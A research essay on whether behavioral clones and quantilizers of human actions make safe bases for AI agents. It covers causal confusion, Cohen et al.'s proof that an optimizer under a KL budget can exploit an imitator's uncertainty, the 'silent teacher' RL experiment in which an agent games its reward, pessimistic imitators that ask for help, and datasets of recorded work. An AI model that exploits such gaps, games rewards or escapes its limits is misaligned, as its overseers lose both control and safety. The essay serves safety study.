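An operator in a power grid's control room might take a line out of service for repair in ten switching steps. After the first step, a banner appears on the screen to show that switching is in progress, and it disappears after the last. A clone trained on recordings of the screen can predict nine of the ten steps from the banner alone, and can predict that the operator will do nothing during the long stretches without one. Developers usually test a clone on recordings kept out of its training, and this one would do very well. But on its own, it would never start a job, and if a display fault turned the banner on, it might start switching off a line that nobody had asked it to touch.

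Causal confusion occurs when a clone relies on something that accompanies an action instead of what caused it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when a driver brakes. A clone that can see the light learns to brake only when it is on, while one that cannot see the dashboard attends to pedestrians and drives well.

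To test this, de Haan and colleagues added a symbol to the Pong screen showing the player's previous move. The clone got better at predicting the expert's moves and worse at playing. They also cite a driving experiment in which clones that could see the car's recent path predicted human driving more accurately but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 versus 3.4, with a lot of variation). A clone's accuracy on recorded data is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it will do when it acts.

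To solve the problem, de Haan and colleagues train a single model that can act on any subset of the possible causes. They then find the right subset by asking the expert what to do in selected situations, or by letting the model act and seeing how well it does. Neither is possible with only an old log. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that needs only recordings, but the method targets the common case where the misleading clue is the previous action.

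Giving the clone some understanding of language doesn't necessarily help. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes tests of robot models that take in images and written instructions. In the training data for one task, packing a fast-food order, the table always had two burgers on it at the start, and the operator always packed one of them first. When the researchers varied the scene, the models lost track of which steps they had completed, even though the instructions were clear. For an operator's written procedure to help, the clone would have to use it when choosing an action, not just have it somewhere in the training data.

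### Acting on information the clone never had

Now suppose the crew may be at line A or line B. The crew's leader phones the operator to say which. The operator switches off that line and tells the crew to begin. The log contains the switching and the message to the crew, but not the phone call. Half the recorded jobs involve line A and half involve line B, and nobody gets hurt in any of them.

The clone doesn't hear the call, so it picks a line at random. It then treats its own choice as if the operator had made it. In the log, switching off line A always meant that the crew was at line A, so the clone tells the crew to begin. Half the time, the crew is at a live line. With θ for the crew's true location,

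P(θ = A | the operator switched off A) = 1,

P(θ = A | the clone switched off A) = 1/2.

The clone uses the first probability when it should use the second. Its data contain no harm, but it endangers the crew in half its jobs, and no value of q makes it a safe base.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. They demonstrate it with a game in which a player repeatedly chooses one of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which one is best and chooses it 60% of the time. In one run, an imitator that treated its own choices as evidence played the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds, never tried the best one, and won five times. When the imitator learned only from its winnings, it settled on the best machine in all three runs.

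Ortega and colleagues point out that this problem would remain even if the log contained every possible sequence of events, because the expert's information would still be missing. In their words, "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions." *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains causal confusion similarly. The hazard on the road makes the driver brake and also leads to the brake light coming on, so a clone that misses the hazard may rely on the light.

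Text models have the same weakness. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a language model lacks the name of a research paper's author and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. It then generates the rest of the answer as if the name were correct, because the people who wrote its training text usually knew the names they gave. But the effect is small if the model's inputs show what the expert knew, as when a shift report mentions the phone call or a log includes a recording of it.

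Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results eliminates self-delusion. The clone in the control room would have to make its mistakes on a simulated grid. The results must come from the environment, because a model retrained only on its own text will confirm its errors. Another approach is to train the clone to detect when it lacks information. In *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), a model learns from experts who take shortcuts across a lake and know which part is unsafe. The model can see the unsafe part only half the time. It trains on pairs of routes from experts who faced the same danger, and so learns to detect when the experts had information it lacks. It then rejects routes across the lake and goes around. To use this method, a grid company would need two independent records of each situation, and most logs have only one.

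### Safety that comes from surrounding checks

Control rooms have safeguards besides the operators' own judgment. Interlocks block dangerous combinations of switches, permissions limit what each person can do, and some orders need a second signature. A clone copies what the operator did with these checks in place, but it may be used somewhere without them.

Suppose operators try to ground a live line once in 1,000 jobs, and an interlock blocks 999 of every 1,000 attempts. The recorded rate of harm is then one in a million jobs. A clone that sends its commands by a route without the interlock would do harm once in 1,000 jobs, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do harm once in ten jobs. The operators may also have been less careful because they knew the interlock was there.

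If the log keeps only the commands that took effect, the clone isn't trained on the blocked attempts and is less likely to copy them. It also isn't trained on the orders a colleague refused to sign, so it has no examples of where the limit is.

One reply is to keep the checks. Arbital suggests imagining a user who operates the AI by remote control, so that the person's outputs have the same format as the AI's. If developers record people this way, the people will face the same interlocks as the system that later replaces them. A second signature is harder to preserve. A colleague who approves ten orders a day can't read 10,000, and a second clone trained on the same records to do the approving would probably share many of the first one's mistakes. Written plans also depend on these checks, but a reader who sees "get this signed" in a plan can tell when that check is missing.

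### Recording the reasons

Defenders of action records can reply that developers could log phone calls, alarms and messages as well as clicks, and ask people to explain themselves as they work. Collecting such explanations is practical on a fairly large scale. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues had 640 people speak their thoughts while playing an arithmetic game, and used software to transcribe and annotate the recordings. In *Thought Cloning* (2023), a model learned from thoughts and actions together. At each step it generated a sentence of thought and then chose an action based on it, and the thoughts contributed a lot to its performance.

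The reasons in current datasets do not always come from the people who acted. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 55 hours of video of experts performing about 10,000 computer tasks, with reasoning that averages 497 words per step, more than most people could say between clicks. For *OpenCUA*, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning afterwards, and training ignored the steps it judged wrong or redundant. In *VideoAgentTrek* (2025), a model writes thoughts to go with video recordings, and its instructions are to treat speech as a weak hint and to prefer the images if the two conflict.

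A model that writes reasons after the fact can make an action easier to learn from, but it can't recover a phone call that isn't in its input. Given a record of the operator switching off line A, it writes that the crew is at line A, which is the same mistake the clone makes. For safety, developers need the reasons people had at the time, even if those reasons are short and badly expressed.

Some systems turn records of actions into text. *Work2Skill* (2026) uses 350 recorded demonstrations to produce written guidance, which computer-use agents then follow without seeing the recordings. Such an agent might benefit from the experience of the people in the recordings, but its base distribution is still that of a text model following instructions.

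### Cloning actions on top of a text model

A clone has to understand language to use recorded reasons, so developers usually start with a pretrained model and train it further on actions. Wang and colleagues did this, and 30% to 60% of their training mixture was general data unrelated to computer use. In one comparison, adding general text slightly improved performance on computer tasks.

A text model's old behavior may survive training on recorded actions. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that fine-tuned models tend to move back toward their pretrained behavior when developers fine-tune them again, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models. But *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that even after a model's measured behavior had returned to its starting point, the model still gave the data from its earlier fine-tuning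 a higher probability than the original model did. So training on recorded actions may have a lasting effect on a text model without fully replacing its old behavior.

Even a small remnant can matter. Let ε be the share of jobs in which the mixed model still acts like the text model, and let h_A and h_T be the chances of harm from the cloned actions and from the text model's behavior. The base's chance of harm is

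(1 − ε)h_A + εh_T.

Suppose the cloned actions do harm once in a million jobs and the text model's behavior does harm 1% of the time. If ε is 0.1%, the base does harm in about 11 of every million jobs, eleven times the rate estimated from the records. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may then do harm about once in 900 jobs instead of once in 10,000. Just to keep the text model from contributing more harm than the recorded actions do, the developers would have to reduce ε to 0.01%.

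Selection can make this worse. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 keeps the top-scoring 0.1% of the base, and 0.1% of the base still comes from the text model. If the text model's plans all score higher than the recorded actions, every plan the quantilizer chooses will come from the text model, and the chance of harm will be 1%. The share of tasks affected also grows if the text model supplies 0.1% of single steps rather than 0.1% of whole plans. The tasks that Wang and colleagues collected have 18.6 steps on average, so nearly 2% of them would contain at least one step from the text model.

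But removing the text model might not remove the harm. The text model's old behavior is most likely to appear in situations the log doesn't cover, and a clone trained only on actions would have to act there too. If the clone did harm in those situations 5% of the time, the total would be about 51 in a million, and the mixed model, at 11 in a million, would be the safer base.

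## The case against relying on any ordinary learned imitator

Better records should improve a clone in the kinds of situations they cover. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this is not enough, because a careful learner has to leave open what people would do in a new kind of situation, and a system that pursues a goal can exploit that uncertainty. The argument applies to clones of both actions and text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version with the same title and nearly the same abstract.

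The system they have in mind starts as an imitator and then undergoes reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error to earn reward. A KL budget limits how far it may move away from the imitator. Imitation without this further optimization worries them much less. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction.

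### Close to the clone, far from the people

KL divergence measures how far one policy is from another, and the direction matters. For a new policy π and a base β,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a)),

where the sum runs over all actions. It is large when π often does things that β rarely does. But training a clone keeps a different quantity small, the divergence of the people from the clone. This penalizes the clone heavily for giving a low probability to something people do, and barely at all for giving a small probability to something they never do.

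Suppose administrators never wipe the customer database, but a clone of them wipes it once in 1,000 jobs. The divergence of the administrators from the clone is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, so the clone looks almost perfect. A new policy identical to the clone has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the administrators, because it sometimes does something they never do. Cohen and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove their Proposition 1, which states that two policies can both be arbitrarily close to a base while one is infinitely far from the other.

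A policy that wipes the database every time is only 6.9 nats from this clone.

### Rules that fit the log

More data should reduce that 0.001 in familiar situations, but Theorem 1, the main result, concerns unfamiliar ones. It assumes an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of careful prediction. The imitator considers every rule for choosing actions that can be written as a computer program. Each rule starts with a weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits, so simpler rules start with more weight. The imitator then multiplies each weight by the probability that the rule gave to the recorded actions, and predicts with the weighted average of all the rules.

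Suppose the administrators delete files only after a backup service confirms that copies exist. In all the years of the log, the service never went offline. Then one night it does. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any rule that fits the log, such as "delete only files with a confirmed copy."
2. Write a second rule that is identical until the backup service first goes offline, and from then on does whatever best serves the stated goal. If the goal is to free disk space, this may mean wiping everything.
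3. The second program is longer by at most some number of bits, Δ. It has to describe the event, the goal and the score to aim for, and it needs a fixed amount of code to find a policy that scores this high. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the first rule.
4. Both rules gave the same probability to every action in the log, so the log doesn't change the ratio between them.
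5. The same construction works for every rule. When the service goes offline, rules that now maximize the goal hold at least a share 2^−Δ of the total weight.

So for every sequence of actions a from then on, the imitator's probability ξ(a) and the maximizing policy's probability π*(a) satisfy

ξ(a) ≥ 2^−Δ π*(a),

and the maximizing policy is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, from the imitator. With Δ = 20, its share is about one in a million, and a system can follow it with certainty for 13.9 nats.

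The administrators would never do this, but nothing in the log rules it out. The penalty also doesn't grow with time. The imitator predicts each action from everything that has happened so far, including the system's own actions, so once the system starts maximizing, the imitator gives more weight to rules under which people maximize. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a clone treats its own choices as if the expert had made them. A system can also act just like the administrators until the service goes offline, with almost no penalty, and then use its whole budget.

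The 20 bits are only an illustration. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of Δ small but don't calculate it, and a program that searches for good policies could easily need several hundred bits. At 300 bits, the policy could require up to 208 nats. If the imitator gave it only the guaranteed minimum probability, a budget of 20 nats would exclude it. But a real clone might give it far more, because in a model pretrained on text, a phrase such as "free as much space as possible" may be enough to pick out the behavior without describing a search procedure.

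### There is always something new

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data help only by leaving fewer simple events that are missing from the log. Once the log includes a night with the backup service offline, for example, any rule about such nights has to fit what the administrators did. The events that are still new take longer to describe, which raises Δ.

Proposition 2 shows that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including log t and log log t. The proof uses the fact that reaching time step T is always a new event. Some enormous values of T, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions, and however long a system has run, another such value is still ahead.

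The event may be extremely far in the future, so the proposition doesn't show that a system that runs for ten years will encounter one that is simple in this sense. But ten years contain only about 315 million seconds, so specifying any one of them as the time to switch takes only about 28 bits.

Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars as practical support, since their developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The cloned administrator might meet a new operating system, servers from a company its employer has just bought, or the first job of 2030. Most of these shouldn't change what a good administrator does. An open-minded learner can consider it highly probable, but not certain, that they don't, and the remaining probability is enough for the optimizing system to exploit.

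### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art. They used the base version, which was trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and unmodified Mixtral played the student. A second, smaller model scored how positive the student's replies were, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

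Unmodified Mixtral was also the base policy, and the agent could diverge from it by a total of at most 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The usual method, a fixed penalty per token, had not worked because the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent found a rewarding strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore built the limit into the agent's network.

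With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and the student tends to stay silent when the teacher does. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used little more, because Mixtral continues a pattern of blank turns once one starts. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it also moved toward silence, but less completely.

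GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral and 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Doubling the conversation to 512 tokens with the same total divergence budget halved the budget per token, but it didn't bring the agent closer to normal behavior. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

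They also believe the agent's behavior moved further from people's than from Mixtral's. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who keeps giving blank replies to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". This is a guess, as they did not measure how often it happens. Web pages may contain many transcripts with turns left blank by faulty formatting, in which case Mixtral was reproducing its data correctly.

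The experiment doesn't verify the theory's claim that high-scoring policies tend to be simple. Silence was simple and probably optimal here, but its optimality didn't make it simple. Cohen and colleagues consider both Mixtral and their reinforcement learning too weak to test the theory directly. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that an agent can push a predictive model into a simple, non-human pattern with a low total penalty. They didn't test a model trained to imitate recorded actions.

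### A quantilizer in place of a KL budget

Cohen and colleagues mention quantilizers as a closely related approach but didn't test one. A quantilizer's limit is stricter, because a budget of 13.9 nats can make a one-in-a-million disaster certain, while a moderate q can't.

But the inequality in the proof holds for every sequence of actions, not just on average, so it also applies to quantilizers. Because a quantilizer gets the highest expected score its density-ratio limit allows, it can score as well as the maximizing policy once 1/q reaches 2^Δ. With Δ = 20, this requires a q of about one in a million if the quantilizer selects complete sequences. If it selects step by step with q = 0.5, its density ratio can reach 2^20 in 20 steps.

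A quantilizer that selects complete sequences with a moderate q avoids the theorem's conclusion, but the clone's harm on the first night with the backup service offline still can't be estimated from the log. Without that estimate, the 1/q bound is of no use. The share 2^−Δ is only a minimum, and a clone that wiped the server on one such night in ten could fit the log just as well.

The theory also concerns a learner that nobody can build. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is just extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about real systems as they become more careful. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites research in which large neural networks also favor simple explanations.

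This supports only part of the analogy, because a network can favor simple rules without spreading probability across many of them. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post about an earlier paper by Cohen's group, Paul Christiano suggested that training a network is more like searching for the single most probable rule. A clone trained this way might give other rules almost no probability, which would leave an optimizer less to exploit. But its behavior on the first offline night would depend on the rule it had learned, and nobody could tell from the log whether that rule was a good one.

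### Taking the lowest probability

An ordinary imitator averages over the rules it considers plausible. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that takes the lowest probability any plausible rule gives to each action. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person to choose with the probability left over. Here is how this might work on the offline night, with three plausible rules:

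| Action | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the backup service | 90% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Move archives to another disk | 10% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Wipe the customer database | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Ask an administrator | | | | 30% |

If the rules had equal weights, an ordinary imitator would wipe the database 6.7% of the time. The pessimistic imitator never does so on its own, because two of the rules exclude that action.

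A rule counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that rule and all the rules ranked above it. A smaller α admits more rules. If the rule that the administrators really follow has starting weight w, it stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

As long as it does, the imitator's probability for each action is no higher than the administrators' own. Theorem 4 of Cohen and colleagues' 2024 paper follows directly: any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the people. The same reasoning works for a quantilizer. If μ is the people's policy and ν the pessimistic imitator, then

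Q(a) ≤ ν(a)/q ≤ μ(a)/q,

so the harm from the quantilizer's own choices is at most 1/q times that of the people, not of an imperfect clone. For this to hold, the leftover probability has to go to asking for help. If designers rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1, some could exceed the administrators' own, and the guarantee would weaken.

### The price of asking

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator at a useful scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models and comparing them might be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. The guarantee also requires the people's true policy to be among the rules considered, and designers must choose α without knowing w. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda name these as the main weaknesses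 of their results, and acknowledge that no computational model will match a real person exactly.

The person must also stay available. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, their first theorem limits the expected sum of θ³ over all time to

|A| α^−3 (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. With ten actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the limit is about 2 × 10^20, which is no practical assurance. A finite sum also permits endless questions. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the system would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and never stop.

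In a small simulation, the imitator did much better than these limits. It stood in for a travel agent who chose restaurants for three clients, each of whom would quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes. There were about half a million candidate rules, including the true one. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Only three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked questions on roughly 4% of those steps.

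Christiano doubted that this would scale. In his example, each wrong rule is dangerous at different moments, and nobody can tell in advance when a given rule will be wrong. The imitator then has to ask about every decision, and the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. He thought w was probably below 2^(−10^14). Cohen agreed that the number of questions could not grow more slowly in that case, but he thought the case was unrealistic because most wrong rules would make mistakes early and be eliminated in large groups.

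Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, sketched a method that needs about log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, where ε is the largest combined starting weight the dangerous rules could have and δ is the smallest starting weight the true rule could have. Christiano accepted this for simple cases but thought ε/δ might be 2^100 or more. He also asked whether it is always safe to wait for an answer. A grid operator's clone that asks for help during a spreading blackout may get its answer too late.

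Other researchers find a similar trade-off under different assumptions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, a learner either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But the rate of asking can fall to zero if the helper's behavior belongs to a class that is learnable in ordinary, low-stakes settings. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove a similar result for environments where some changes are permanent, using a learner that transfers knowledge between similar situations. To apply this to the cloned administrator, someone would have to decide whether a night without the backup service is similar to an ordinary one.

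Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give up some of the guarantee for a method that developers can run. The method draws an output from one of k models at random and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R rejections, it gives no answer. The risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, and developers don't need to know which models those are.

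But even harmless language models may agree too rarely for this to produce many answers. Clones trained on the same log share its gaps, so they may instead agree on the same bad action. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) adds a step that excludes models identified as unsafe for a particular task, but this would not help if all the clones were unsafe in the same way.

Ebtekar and Cohen propose an agent that doesn't use an imitator. Its rewards are always between 0 and 1, but its initial beliefs allow for rewards as low as some large negative number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. Whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. They prove that the agent's own optimizing choices won't cause any sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused one. This design is also theoretical,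 and it relies on the mentors being safe in situations that may be new to them too.

A commenter in a LessWrong thread on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that such plans stop working once someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another commenter said he would happily reward a cure for malaria even if he wouldn't have taken any of the steps toward it himself, and wondered what an uncertain imitator would ask in that case. Cohen and colleagues partly agree, since they expect their method to allow decently superhuman performance but not the best possible.

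### Where stakes still matter

On this view, high stakes in the data do little to make an ordinary clone reliable in a new situation. The theorem holds however the people behaved, so a log from pilots who would die in a crash leaves the same kind of doubt about unprecedented events as a log from volunteers on a simulator. Coverage matters more, because each new kind of event in the data removes a simple occasion on which the clone might depart from what people would do. This favors text, which covers more kinds of events, although Proposition 2 implies that no amount of data removes every such occasion.

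Stakes matter a great deal with the pessimistic imitator, because if the people it imitates are careless, the base will be careless too. Whoever answers its questions also needs a reason to be careful, and has to answer in the situations where experience helps least.

Records can't replace that person, but they can reduce the number of questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest starting with a long run of demonstrations, which usually raises the weight of the true rule before the system acts alone. This works best when the plausible rules disagree about the recorded situations. Records of a thousand nights when the backup service worked would contain very little information about what administrators do when it fails.

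## What records of real actions contain and how much safety they can show

To use the 1/q bound, developers need an estimate of the base's average harm. The main advantage of operational records is that developers can estimate this by counting how many recorded jobs ended badly. How useful the count is depends on who acted and what they stood to lose, what the collectors removed, and whether anyone recorded the outcomes.

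Few public datasets of people using computers allow such a count.

### Demonstrations and daily use

Most of the data in papers on computer-use agents is from staged demonstrations, though the papers often call it natural or real-world. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) describes its data as "real-world interactions of expert users". The experts were annotators from a data-labeling company who made up everyday tasks, such as drafting a document, and then carried them out. For the *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), which covers blind and sighted users, the recording program offered participants tasks from a list and closed almost every other open application before each task.

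Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, present a method for identifying the separate tasks in recordings of ordinary work, where people switch between jobs. Their human test data came from sessions in which each person did one assigned task from start to finish. The team cut up these sessions and shuffled the pieces together to imitate ordinary work. The sessions came from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which hired three freelancers for each task through Upwork. The freelancers were working professionals with client ratings to protect, but they did this work for a study. They could also use AI tools, so some of the recorded actions may show a person handing the work to a machine.

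Wang and colleagues collected AgentNet, the largest of these sets of staged desktop tasks, from students, annotation companies and a crowdsourcing site. The annotation cost about $20,000, less than a dollar a task, and people completed roughly ten tasks an hour. Annotators chose from about 200 popular applications and websites, and could take ideas from YouTube tutorials. Reviewers rejected tasks with fewer than five steps and anything containing private information, which the consent form forbade people to record.

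The privacy rule protected the annotators, but it also removed much of the data that would help measure harm. Paying a bill or signing a lease involves private information, and a mistake in either can be expensive. The length rule similarly excludes actions like deleting a folder, which takes only a step or two. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their data are also biased because they leave out everyone who understood the risks of being recorded and declined. Those people may be more careful than average.

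*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) used data much closer to an operational record. Software took screenshots on the phones of 20 adults throughout four weeks in 2021, and nobody gave the participants tasks. They shopped, banked, played games and wrote to people they knew, so their own money and friendships were at stake.

A model then described each action from the screenshots. In a test on one researcher's computer sessions, these descriptions scored 0.60 out of 1 for similarity to human descriptions, or 0.70 when the model also had the keystrokes and clicks, which the phone data lacked. Shaikh and colleagues think that screenshots alone miss short bursts of typing, such as a single terminal command. Such omissions hardly matter on a phone, but they matter on a server, where a single command can erase a disk.

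| Source | Amount of data | Who acted | Who chose the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 22,625 tasks | Students and paid annotators | Mostly the annotators |
| *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* | 56,000 screenshots | Annotators from a labeling company | The annotators |
| *VideoAgentTrek* | 39,000 videos, about 1.52 million steps | Makers of tutorial videos | The makers |
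| Jiang and colleagues | 38 sessions, 42.8 hours | Hired freelancers | The researchers |
| Shaikh and colleagues | 359,219 actions, 1,837 hours | 20 phone users | The users, in daily life |

The tutorials are probably the least useful for counting harm, because someone who makes a mistake while filming can start again. Even the phone data cover only what happened on the screen, so if a user sent money to a scammer, the screenshots would show an ordinary transfer.

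Staged recordings have some value for safety. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that people did more than AI agents on the same tasks to correct mistakes, ask for help or recover when something went wrong. A clone of the people could pick up these habits if nobody edits them out as clutter. But a staged dataset with no disasters in it is weak evidence that the people were careful, since most of their mistakes could not have hurt anyone.

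### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026, Meta introduced a program to record its US employees at work and use the recordings to train AI agents. The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements* describes the plan, based on a memo that Reuters obtained. The software would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on an undisclosed list of work applications and websites. Employees could help "by just doing their daily work." The result would have been a record of real actions, and potentially a very large one.

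Many employees objected because they worried that the software would capture passwords and immigration documents, and that they were training their replacements. Meta was about to cut a tenth of its workforce, and The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents* reports that Meta's chief technology officer expected agents to eventually do most of the work. Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews.

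In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. An employee used Anthropic's model Claude to analyze the log files, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme*. The analysis indicated that the software also captured code changes, clipboard activity and the websites people visited. Managers said the analysis was inaccurate but gave no detailed technical explanation.

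Meta halted the program on June 22 after it emerged that anyone at the company could read sensitive data from it. The exposed material included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions, according to *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026). Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the program was still suspended in mid-September but had not been canceled. Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned. The company has not said whether it trained any models on the data.

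Even without the leak, the recordings would have been limited evidence of safety. Meta wanted examples of people choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and little can go wrong in most such work. Developers can learn almost nothing from a million harmless menu choices about how the same people behave when they can delete a customer's account. The news reports also mention no attempt to record how the work turned out.

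People who know they are being recorded may behave differently. If employees take fewer shortcuts under observation, the damage is limited, because a clone learns from the same careful behavior that the harm count covers. The count becomes misleading if the extra care happens off the screen, for example when someone checks a printed procedure before clicking. Resentment could have the opposite effect, since an employee who expects the system to take his job has little reason to teach it well, although no one has reported sabotage at Meta.

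The pause button is a bigger problem. Meta introduced it for sensitive tasks, so people would tend to pause recording when they had the most to lose, and the remaining record would make the work look safer than it was.

### Hospitals, roads and control rooms

Clinical records more often include outcomes. MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital, records the drugs that clinicians gave and deaths in the hospital or within a year of discharge. Its curators removed names and shifted dates before release. But a treatment did not necessarily cause a death that followed it. Sicker patients tend to get stronger drugs, so the strongest drugs may precede the most deaths even if they save lives.

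Suppose one in ten patients in intensive care dies. If developers count every death as harm, the upper limit on the probability of harm from a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is 100%, which rules nothing out. To get a tighter limit, they have to estimate how many patients would have lived under different treatment, and they can't settle that from the records alone.

Driving records make it easier to see what went wrong. SHRP 2, a large American study in the early 2010s, put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. They drove wherever they normally would and shared the danger of any crash. They knew about the cameras, but it is hard to stay on one's best behavior for months. Serious crashes are hard to miss and usually come within seconds of the actions that led to them.

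A power-grid operator's switching log has many of the same advantages. The operator is trained, the equipment is live, and a serious mistake normally leads to an investigation. However, grid companies rarely publish these logs, and any one company has few serious accidents to count. The log also needs to be linked to the accident reports, because otherwise a switching order that injured someone looks like any other order.

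### Whose actions to pool

A near-perfect clone of one person leaves a quantilizer little to select from. Suppose the clone gives 99.9% of its probability to what the person is about to do and the remaining 0.1% to higher-scoring actions. With q = 0.01, the higher-scoring actions make up a tenth of what the quantilizer samples from, so it copies the person nine times out of ten. With q = 0.001, it never copies the person and chooses only among the higher-scoring actions, many of which may be errors in the clone.

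Real predictors of phone use are far from this accuracy. Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate model for each user to predict the next eight actions from the last sixteen. Plain behavioral cloning scored 0.21 out of 1 for similarity to what the user did. A more elaborate model, which could look up its earlier reasoning about the user, scored 0.38. Its predictions were mostly right 17% of the time. When it made 20 attempts, at least one was mostly right 36% of the time. An administrator following a written procedure would probably be much easier to predict.

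One way to restore variety is to predict what the person would have done in slightly different circumstances. For example, a model could predict the choice if the options had been listed in a different order, or if a different word had just crossed the person's mind. The idea is that people pass over many reasonable plans because they didn't think of them, not because they judged them bad. But some changes make the decision worse. If the imagined room is warmer, the model may predict that the person will leave without a coat on a cold day.

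Pooling many people's records is simpler, but it makes the clone less specific to any one person. When Shaikh and colleagues trained their elaborate model on ten users and tested it on five others, it scored about 0.26. Models trained separately on each of those five averaged 0.38, although the two tests are not exactly alike.

Some of the variety that pooling adds is useless to a quantilizer. A blind user may press Tab six times to reach a button that a sighted user clicks. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that the two groups differed sharply in such low-level actions but largely used the same methods for the larger job. Pooling their records makes the keystrokes in the base more varied, but to free more disk space, the quantilizer needs records of people who do the job in different ways.

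Careless people are a more serious problem. If 100 administrators contribute equally to the base, each supplies 1% of it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can then reproduce any one of them exactly, and it will do so if that person's actions score best and are distinct from everyone else's. When the goal is to free disk space quickly, the administrator who never checks the backups may well score best, and the quantilizer could then copy that person even if the other 99 are careful.

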